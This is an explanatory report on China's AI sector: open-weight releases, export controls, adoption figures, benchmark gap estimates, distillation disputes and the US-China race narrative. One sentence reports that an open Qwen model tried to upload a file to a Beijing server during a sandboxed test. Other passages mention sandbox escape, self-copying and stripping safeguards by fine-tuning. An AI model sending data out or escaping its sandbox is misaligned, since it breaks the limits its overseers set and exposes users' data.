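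The postponed AI law may further test whether the government always puts growth first. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. If the government passes a law with binding safety tests for frontier models while its AI companies are still short of money, that would be strong evidence that it does not.

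## Why do Chinese developers give models away, and how widely is AI used in China?

Chinese developers give models away mainly to win users they can't easily reach otherwise, because they lack the chips, the reputation or the sales staff. Giving models away earns little money directly, so some developers now keep their best models closed. More than half of China's population uses generative AI, by the official count, but there is much less evidence on how deeply businesses use it.

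### What a company gains

A shortage of chips limits how many users a Chinese developer can serve on its own, as Moonshot found after launching Kimi K3. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run it on their own hardware. The model then reaches customers the developer couldn't have served, but they pay the company hosting it. Fireworks AI, a Californian company, hosts Chinese models for large businesses. It has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to an investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals*.

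Moonshot is trying to get some of that money back. It published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and anyone may use and modify the model. But a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Open weights also make Chinese models easier for foreign companies to trust. A company that would never send its files to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines, where the developer doesn't see the data. The chief executive of Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, told the press that it had halved its AI spending by switching to Kimi and Z.ai's GLM, Inc. Russia reported. Some worries remain even when a company runs the model itself. Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes with Alibaba, said in October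 that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

Outsiders also improve the models for free. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 versions that other people had modified. The best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, especially among small models. These scores probably overstate the improvement, because the best of so many versions will have scored well partly through luck or training for the test.

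Alibaba has the clearest way to profit from free models, since it sells cloud computing. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need the cloud for their finished products (Jordamøn, 2026, *The open-source runway*). By early 2026, Alibaba Cloud's AI revenue had at least doubled year on year for nine quarters in a row, though it's unclear how many of the customers came through the free models. A start-up without a cloud business has to hope that a famous model will attract investors, staff and paying users.

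### What the state gains

Jin and colleagues found that Chinese policy documents link openness to a larger community of developers, to technical standards and to self-reliance. They compare open models with OpenHarmony, the operating system Huawei developed after losing access to parts of Google's Android. Chinese companies have a similar reason to avoid relying on American AI, since they could lose access to it but can keep using an open model once they have its weights. OpenAI does not serve users in China directly, and Anthropic estimates that cutting off Chinese customers cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*.

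Free models may also bring China influence abroad. If foreign developers build their tools around Qwen, Alibaba's technical choices become the default for people who have no other connection with China. Thorbecke writes in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that Qwen models support the Singapore government's AI work. An essay in The Wire China predicted that the goodwill from such projects would keep Beijing in favour of open source.

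The state has supported open models more with words than with money. According to ChinaTalk, officials took up the phrase "open source" after companies had succeeded with it, and funding for open models never followed. The idea wasn't new to officials, since the 2021 five-year plan had encouraged open-source communities. Still, commercial motives probably explain more of what companies have released than state support does.

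### How far the models have spread abroad

Qwen is the most downloaded family of open models. Developers downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times in the six months to mid-August 2026, compared with 418 million times for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports these figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

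The number of users is well below the 3 billion downloads, because automated systems often fetch the same model again each time they start a new server, and one user can download several of the more than 460 models Alibaba has published. Jordamøn put Qwen's all-time total at just over a billion in January 2026, so the next few months apparently brought about three times as many downloads as all the years before. Automated downloads probably account for some of that increase.

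Usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Yicai Global reported that by 11 October, Chinese models had led American ones in weekly usage on OpenRouter for 24 weeks in a row. But these figures exclude requests sent directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, and anything people type into ChatGPT. OpenRouter also attracts developers who shop around on price, so its figures are a good guide to those developers' preferences but not to the whole market.

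Thorbecke reports that a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that, among companies pitching to the firm that use open-source AI, about 80% use Chinese models. Jordamøn gives the popular version of this statistic, that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese models, but the estimate excludes start-ups that use only closed models. Prominent users of Chinese models include the coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb, whose customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen.

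### Why the models are cheap to run

Chinese developers have worked hard on methods that get more out of each chip. Three of them matter most for running a model cheaply.

A mixture-of-experts model consists partly of many separate blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router picks a few experts to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them at a time, or less than 4%. This greatly reduces the computation for each token but not the memory needed, because the next token may need any of the other experts.

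Sparse attention reduces the computation needed to process long texts. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A model with sparse attention first uses a little computation to estimate which earlier tokens matter, then compares the new token only with those. DeepSeek used a form of sparse attention in its V3.2 model.

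Storing a model's parameters at lower precision reduces the memory it needs. Developers commonly use 16 bits per parameter, but 8 or even 4 can be enough if the rounding errors are handled well. Moonshot applies the rounding during training, so that the model learns to work with it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters would fill about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits.

Even a 1.4-terabyte model needs a server full of AI chips, so most people who want to use the largest open models pay somebody to host them. Much smaller versions can run on a laptop or a phone. American developers use similar methods, so the low prices of Chinese models also reflect thin profit margins and the price war in China.

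### Will the best models stay open?

Alibaba first kept a major model closed in September 2025, with Qwen3-Max. In April 2026 it released several more closed models within days, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. Tencent's and Baidu's flagship models and ByteDance's video generator, Seedance 2.0, were also closed. According to ChinaTalk, the companies kept models closed because they needed to make money and couldn't raise nearly as much from investors as American laboratories could.

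Thorbecke replied that giving up openness could do China more harm than good, and for a while events seemed to support this. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July. In August, Alibaba announced that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Moonshot then released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). But on 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model and promised only smaller open versions (The Straits Times, *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*).

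The most likely reason Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed is money, though this is an inference. The company wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years, and customers will pay the most for its strongest model.

Another possible reason is a set of export controls that the Commerce Ministry proposed on 16 October. Unlike the internet regulator's filing rules, these would cover the weights themselves. Exporters would need a licence for any model that had at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, or ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Only four Chinese models had reached the size threshold by then, and none was known to have reached the training threshold.

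China's proposed export controls would restrict open models only lightly. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that open releases would get automatic licences almost immediately, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs without a licence. The controls were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), but a duty to register exports took effect at once. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

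Colville suggests in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the ministry mainly wants to monitor releases, but notes that the draft would also let it delay or block them. China has never used automatic licences for technology, and those for imported goods usually take ten working days. The draft would also ban the export of AI that is very good at writing malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. This ban could become the most important part of the draft, because general-purpose models are getting better at hacking as they improve at programming.

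Chinese developers seem likely to keep giving some models away and charging for others. Companies with a cloud business have good reason to charge for their best model and give away the smaller ones. Start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have less to lose by staying open, at least until they need the income.

### The safety objection

Opponents of open weights argue that a developer can't take back a dangerous model after releasing it. Anyone can remove its safeguards with some further training, and the developer can't see how they use it or cut off their access. To reduce this risk, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. But the released version solved 81% of the problems on a difficult cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for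 the unrestricted version. An attacker could also try to train the missing skills back in.

Defenders of open models reply that closed models leave a powerful technology in the hands of a few companies. Outsiders can inspect open models, they argue, and people protecting computer systems can use them as freely as attackers can. This is fairly convincing for models well behind the frontier, because attackers can already get something as good elsewhere. It is less convincing for an open model close to the best, because the company behind a closed model can at least ban an attacker's account.

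### Who uses AI in China?

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, publishes the official count of people who use generative AI.

| Date | Users | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% |
| June 2026 | over 700 million | over 50% |

The figures come from The Star's *China's generative AI users double to 515 million* (2025), Zhang's *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (2026) and Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The number of users more than doubled in the first half of 2025, when DeepSeek became famous, and has grown more slowly since. Xinhua's Chinese-language report describes the latest total as an estimate. The total includes people who occasionally ask a chatbot a question as well as those who work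 with one all day. About 76% of users ask AI questions, and 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides.

CNNIC's figure can't be compared directly with the US figure in Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), so the two don't show that Chinese people use AI more than Americans do. CNNIC gives a share of the whole population, whereas Microsoft estimates that 31.3% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United States used AI in early 2026. That ranks the country 21st in the world. (The United Arab Emirates came first, with 70.1%.) Microsoft bases its estimates on activity on its own platforms, and its data are thin for parts of China, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes.

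More than 30% of larger manufacturers use AI, according to CNNIC figures reported in CCTV's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026). The category covers industrial companies with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan (about US$3 million), so it leaves out most small workshops. A factory that uses one camera to check for faulty parts could presumably count the same as one that has reorganised its entire production line around AI.

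AI is common in Chinese consumer products, but how much people use it is less clear. Brookings lists voice assistants in cars from Nio, XPeng and BYD, robotaxis from Baidu and others, and a phone by ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant can operate apps for the owner. Such phones have had trouble getting access to major apps, including WeChat. CNNIC found that 38.7% of internet users had bought a smart device online in the previous six months, but this includes phones and tablets that many would have bought anyway.

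The evidence on AI use in farming and public services is mostly plans and product launches. The State Council made AI in agriculture a goal in June 2026, and developers released several farming models in the year before, but neither fact shows how many farmers have used those models.

Production of humanoid robots is well ahead of their use. CNNIC expects Chinese companies to make more than 100,000 in 2026. Yet a research institute under the industry ministry warned in October that a large gap remained between demonstrations and real work, according to Colville. The institute put the yearly cost of running and maintaining one humanoid at 500,000 to 700,000 yuan (roughly US$70,000 to US$100,000), far more than the wages for most of the jobs a robot might replace. Companies have rented robots out for performances, but daily rates have fallen by 80% to 90% since early 2025.

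### Is China better at inventing than at spreading technology?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023) that people overrate China because they judge it by its inventions. Technologies such as electricity and computing made countries powerful when many ordinary businesses adopted them, which took decades and required many competent engineers outside the leading companies. Ding found that China did much better on measures of innovation, such as research and patents, than on measures of how widely its businesses used new technology.

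China went from 249 million chatbot users to over 700 million in eighteen months, which counts against a simple version of Ding's argument, that the country is slow to take up new technology in general. Free models also remove a common obstacle, since a small company can try one without buying a licence. But Ding's argument is mainly about productive use across the economy, and personal uses such as asking a chatbot for a recipe are weak evidence of that.

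The business data are more mixed. If the 30% figure for larger manufacturers is roughly right, AI has spread well beyond a few showcase factories. But Chinese companies still pay very little for AI. All Chinese models together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, though part of that gap reflects low prices, so the difference in use is smaller. ChinaTalk also sees little sign that AI has made it easier to sell business software in China. Robots fit Ding's description best, because Chinese companies can build them in large numbers but have few customers who can use them profitably.

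Overall, the 2025 and 2026 data weaken Ding's argument as it applies to consumers and leave it open for businesses. Testing it properly would require surveys that ask Chinese and American companies the same questions about what they use AI for and how much it raises their output. It would also require more time, since Ding's historical cases unfolded over decades.

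## How far behind are Chinese models, and how is the gap measured?

The best Chinese models available in late 2026 are probably about seven months behind the best American ones. Other published figures range from a gap of 3% to an American lead of more than a year. Many of them differ because they measure different things. A percentage compares scores on one day, while a lag in months measures how long ago an American model first performed as well. Neither covers models that companies haven't released.

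Moonshot's Kimi K3 got very different results depending on who tested it and how. In July 2026 it ranked first for coding on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, NDTV reported. It ranked third in the world on a widely used index that month, but only ninth by mid-September. British and American government testers found it far behind the newest American models at hacking.

### Votes

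Arena shows users two answers from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports this difference as a 2.7% gap, which was widely covered, including in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

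The 2.7% gap doesn't mean much, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% even though no vote had changed. The 39-point lead is easier to interpret as a win rate. By the usual chess formula, people would choose the American model about 56% of the time, leaving out ties. The Next Web contrasts the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those look like differences in test scores, so the two figures probably aren't comparable.

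Votes also depend on what people ask. Two good answers to an easy question are hard to tell apart, so a model could be much worse at difficult research problems and still win nearly half the votes.

### Combined test scores

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number. On the index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Yet at the start of September the best open-weight model had been only three points behind the leader, according to a Mozilla study covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

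Between September and November, American companies released stronger models, but Artificial Analysis also changed its tests. Chinese models do somewhat worse on the added tests, one of which measures how often a model makes things up. The 3-point gap in September and the 18-point gap in November are therefore on different scales, so they don't show that the gap grew sixfold.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the gap at 6% in July, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Inc. Russia reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was about 3% by early October. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on a benchmark called LiveBench, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. How large that difference seems depends on how it is expressed. If the scores are roughly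 the share of questions answered correctly, DeepSeek's model scored 3% lower but made 14% more mistakes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the think tank SCSP, uses approximate values read off Epoch AI's chart of the index. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, so K3 seems to have brought China closer again, though not quite as close as R1 had.

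Ranks are less informative than scores. Kimi K3 would have fallen from third to ninth even if each newer American model had beaten it by only a fraction of a point.

### Government tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together in July and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In ExploitBench, one of the two main tests, a model gets 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and tries to turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code they like. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

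The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable American models completed it in six and seven.

The results are good evidence of a large gap in hacking, but much weaker evidence about general ability. The testers called them preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. Developers can also choose to limit a model's hacking skills, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, so a low score for that model wouldn't show that the company couldn't do better.

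CAISI tested a wider range of skills in DeepSeek's V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to current American models. CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5, except in mathematics, where it nearly matched the best models.

CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening, while it stayed fairly steady on the Artificial Analysis index. The Decoder suspects a political agenda because CAISI belongs to the US government, which is a reason to want outside checks. Independent researchers who use private tests find a gap close to the eight-month figure. According to NDTV, UK AISI has estimated a shorter lag for open-weight models, of four to seven months, down from six to ten months.

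### Lag in months

Researchers measure the gap in months by looking up when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Using this method, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models as a group have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The two averages cover different periods and sets of models, although the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

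In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time China will need to match today's best American model. The two gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed.

A backward-looking gap can differ from the time needed to catch up, as Mozilla's figures show. Mozilla used data from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length is how long the tasks take people. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also estimated that the length of task open models could handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If the 4.4 months is a backward-looking gap, meaning the time since closed models were at the open models' level, open models were 0.8 doublings behind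 (4.4 divided by 5.5). At their own faster pace, they would need about three months to close that gap.

If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones within about eleven months. Very little other evidence suggests this, and the late-November comparison suggests the opposite. Mozilla also advocates open models. The calculation mainly shows how much projected gaps depend on growth rates estimated from a few models.

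### Practising for the test

Developers can improve a model's benchmark scores without making it equally better at other tasks, for example by training it on published questions or on many similar ones. Private benchmarks reduce this problem because developers never see the questions.

Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. The analysis predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but early results on private tests reportedly showed the same pattern for GLM-5.2. American developers may also teach to the test, so the practice can explain the larger gap on private tests only if Chinese developers do it much more.

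### Models that haven't been released

Epoch AI dates models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the American lead. That figure is a personal estimate and could easily be wrong by a month or two in either direction, because companies rarely publish when an internal model reached a given level.

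The public gap can also change just because companies change their release schedules. If American companies started holding models back for an extra six months of safety testing, Chinese models would seem to catch up, even though the American companies' internal systems were as far ahead as before. The public gap is the relevant one for customers choosing a product, but the internal gap matters more to anyone worried about which country will first build AI that can do AI research.

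### Distillation

Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones despite having far fewer chips. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese models' abilities into a part that comes from China's own computing power, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States. Espionage and smuggled chips contribute to the American part, but the biggest dispute is over distillation.

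In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, records its answers, and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The teacher's reasoning, if the developer can get it, is especially useful because it shows how to reach an answer. The student then learns cheaply what the teacher's developer had to discover through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever worked. American companies use more than half of their computing power for methods like reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

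Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American companies object when rivals secretly distil American models in violation of the terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September it had alleged that five Chinese companies collected over 180 million messages in five months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of these.

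The US government has taken up the complaint. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets and predicted that models built this way would be unreliable (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

At a meeting in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) also defends the practice as widely accepted, and sees Washington's campaign as an effort to keep the market aligned with American interests. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that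 distillation explains their progress.

Chinese developers almost certainly use American models' outputs. Reuters found the practice in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents. The message counts are less certain because they come from Anthropic, which wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation, and nobody outside the company has verified them.

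The counts are also a poor guide to how much anyone gained. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February. DeepSeek had used 800,000 examples from its own best model to train one small model, so 150,000 would add little. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, thinks the three campaigns likely had very mixed effects, though he notes that the companies may have had other usage that Anthropic didn't trace.

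### The Institute for Progress estimate

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of distillation comes from the Institute for Progress, which estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should put American models about 13 months ahead. ChinaTalk reports that, by the institute's estimate, distillation lets Chinese models recover about 6.5 of those months.

1. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months of lead (13 divided by 4).
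2. The 6.5 months that distillation recovers are worth two doublings, or four times as much computing power. 80,000 Hours makes the same comparison.
3. Subtracting 6.5 from 13 leaves 6.5 months, which is close to the measured lag.

The first step assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time. Four doublings in 13 months implies growth of about 13-fold a year, which is probably too fast for chips alone, so the estimate presumably counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If the true rate were eightfold a year, a 16-fold advantage would equal a 16-month lead.

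The result also depends on the 16-fold figure, which is uncertain because the size of China's chip stock is uncertain. With an eightfold advantage, the expected lead would be just under 10 months, and distillation would need to explain only about three months. With a 32-fold advantage, it would need to explain nearly 10 months.

The Institute for Progress based its estimate for distillation partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, in which the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on the 800,000 examples. But that model was weak and had much to learn from R1. A large model already near the frontier would probably gain less.

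The biggest problem is that the estimate attributes the whole difference between 13 months and 6.5 to distillation. This implies that Chinese developers have gained nothing, on balance, from published research, hiring from American companies or their own efficiency, which is hard to believe. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team used limited public information to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months. Several laboratories also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI showed it was possible.

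ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, for all the advantages of following close behind a leader. For example, training data and practice environments become much cheaper a few months after they first go on sale. ChinaTalk tentatively estimates that drafting is worth a little more than 6.5 months. It thinks it unlikely that Chinese developers are simply more efficient, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments. If the estimate is right, distillation must be worth less, since it is only one part of drafting.

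The sceptics accept that distillation helps. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a frontier model's outputs are a fantastic way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. By contrast, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to the Institute for Progress's result. An effect of roughly two to six months seems plausible, which would make distillation important but not the whole explanation.

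Better evidence may come soon, because American companies have made distillation harder. Anthropic says early signs point to a 90% to 99% fall in the data distillers collect. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 0.2% of attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra, down from 54% against GPT-6 Astra. Distillers can still train on what a coding model visibly does, such as editing files and running tests. Anthropic also expects them to find ways round its defences.

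ByteDance may provide another test, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Zhang reportedly argued that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it difficult to pull ahead. If ByteDance obeys the ban and keeps up with Chinese rivals that still distil, the higher estimates of how much distillation helps will look doubtful. A wider gap across all Chinese developers would be harder to interpret, since Washington restricted their access to rented chips at about the same time.

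### The gap in late 2026

The best estimate is that publicly available Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, with a plausible range of four to ten months. Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and Tom's Hardware suggests the gap may now be as much as nine months. The low end of the range comes from public benchmarks and Mozilla's estimate, and the high end from private tests. If American companies' internal models are about two months further ahead, as ChinaTalk guesses, the lag behind the best American systems is about nine months, but could be anywhere from six to twelve.

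Trump claimed in September that the United States was a year or more ahead. That could be true of hacking or of unreleased models, but for AI in general it is at or above the top of the range of estimates. Anthropic argues that the United States could achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes that help Chinese developers keep up. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, which fits the measurements better.

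## Is there a US-China race, or mainly a story about one?

To show that the United States and China are racing, we would need evidence that each had changed its speed, spending or safety work because of the other. A seven-month gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show this. The two governments do respond to each other in this way when competing for power. There is much less evidence that the countries are racing each other to AGI or ASI, and most people who describe such a race are American.

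It is hard to show that one side acted because of the other. American companies would spend heavily on AI even if China had no AI industry, so their large budgets are weak evidence of a race. A decision that makes sense only as a response to the rival, such as a ban on selling it chips, is better evidence. Officials sometimes name the rival when they drop a safety rule, which is also evidence, though they may have wanted to drop the rule anyway.

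### The case against the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, made the best-known case against the race story in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which first circulated in May 2025. The paper compares American talk of a race with how people in China frame their own AI work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the story of China racing to artificial superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

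*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that only one country has companies that fit that description. He also argues that many of the people promoting the story of a race gain from it, through investments, looser rules or political influence.

This claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke accept that the two countries will be rivals in AI for now, and deny only that China is racing to AGI. China's published plans support their view, since the plans are mostly about adopting AI.

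One reply is that outsiders should judge China by what it does. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion titled *The AGI race between the US and China doesn’t exist* pointed out that Chinese researchers do a great deal of work on large language models, even though China is supposedly not interested in them. The objection is reasonable, but China's behaviour is mixed. Its developers build models close to the frontier and some of their founders want AGI, yet the state has not gathered the country's scarce chips into a few huge clusters. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the competition is real but the idea of a decisive race to AGI is an incomplete basis for strategy.

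In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published "When the chips are down", about how technology companies spread the story. Liu based much of the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* on this research. The article's evidence includes newspaper advertisements, executives' essays, congressional testimony, policy submissions, political donations, government contracts and officials' career histories. For example, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military, took out a full-page advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War".

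The article shows that companies used the China argument to ask for many things, from military contracts to lighter regulation. It relies on selected examples, so it offers weaker evidence on whether the argument changed anyone's mind. Its evidence also makes it harder to dismiss the story as just a sales pitch. Some of the people behind the 2022 chip controls had worked on catastrophic risks from AI, and the foundation that funded two of the influential think tanks is also Transformer's main funder.

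*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) uses a more systematic method, thematic analysis, to study the Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Researchers read the transcripts and grouped recurring ideas into themes, one of which was "AI nationalism". Industry witnesses linked lightly regulated AI to American values, and a number of senators then made the same link. However, witnesses usually testify before senators question them, so the order doesn't show that the senators got the idea from industry.

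### How the story took hold in Washington

American fears of losing to China grew after the State Council published its national AI plan in 2017. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors.

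After ChatGPT, some officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but changed what counts as winning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title and compares the contest to the space race. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI, and David Sacks, then the administration's lead adviser on AI, defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology. Selling chips to China looks sensible if the race is for market share, whereas someone who expects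 the first AGI to settle the whole contest would want to withhold them.

In September 2026, US politicians used the race argument against some of the people who had made it earlier. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within six to twelve months AI might coordinate swarms of agents able to take over the internet. He called for companies to slow down together, with help from governments. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The next day, Trump played down the need for checks on AI and said he wanted to keep the American lead, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to an AFP report on TechCentral.ie.

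This weakens the view that companies promote the race story because it benefits them. The heads of three leading developers wanted to slow down, and politicians responded with the argument that OpenAI and Anthropic had used when asking for government help in 2025. Sacks suggested that the call for a slowdown was also self-interested, because the leading companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. That may be part of the reason, but a company that wanted to promote the race story would probably not have called for a joint slowdown.

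### Where each side has reacted to the other

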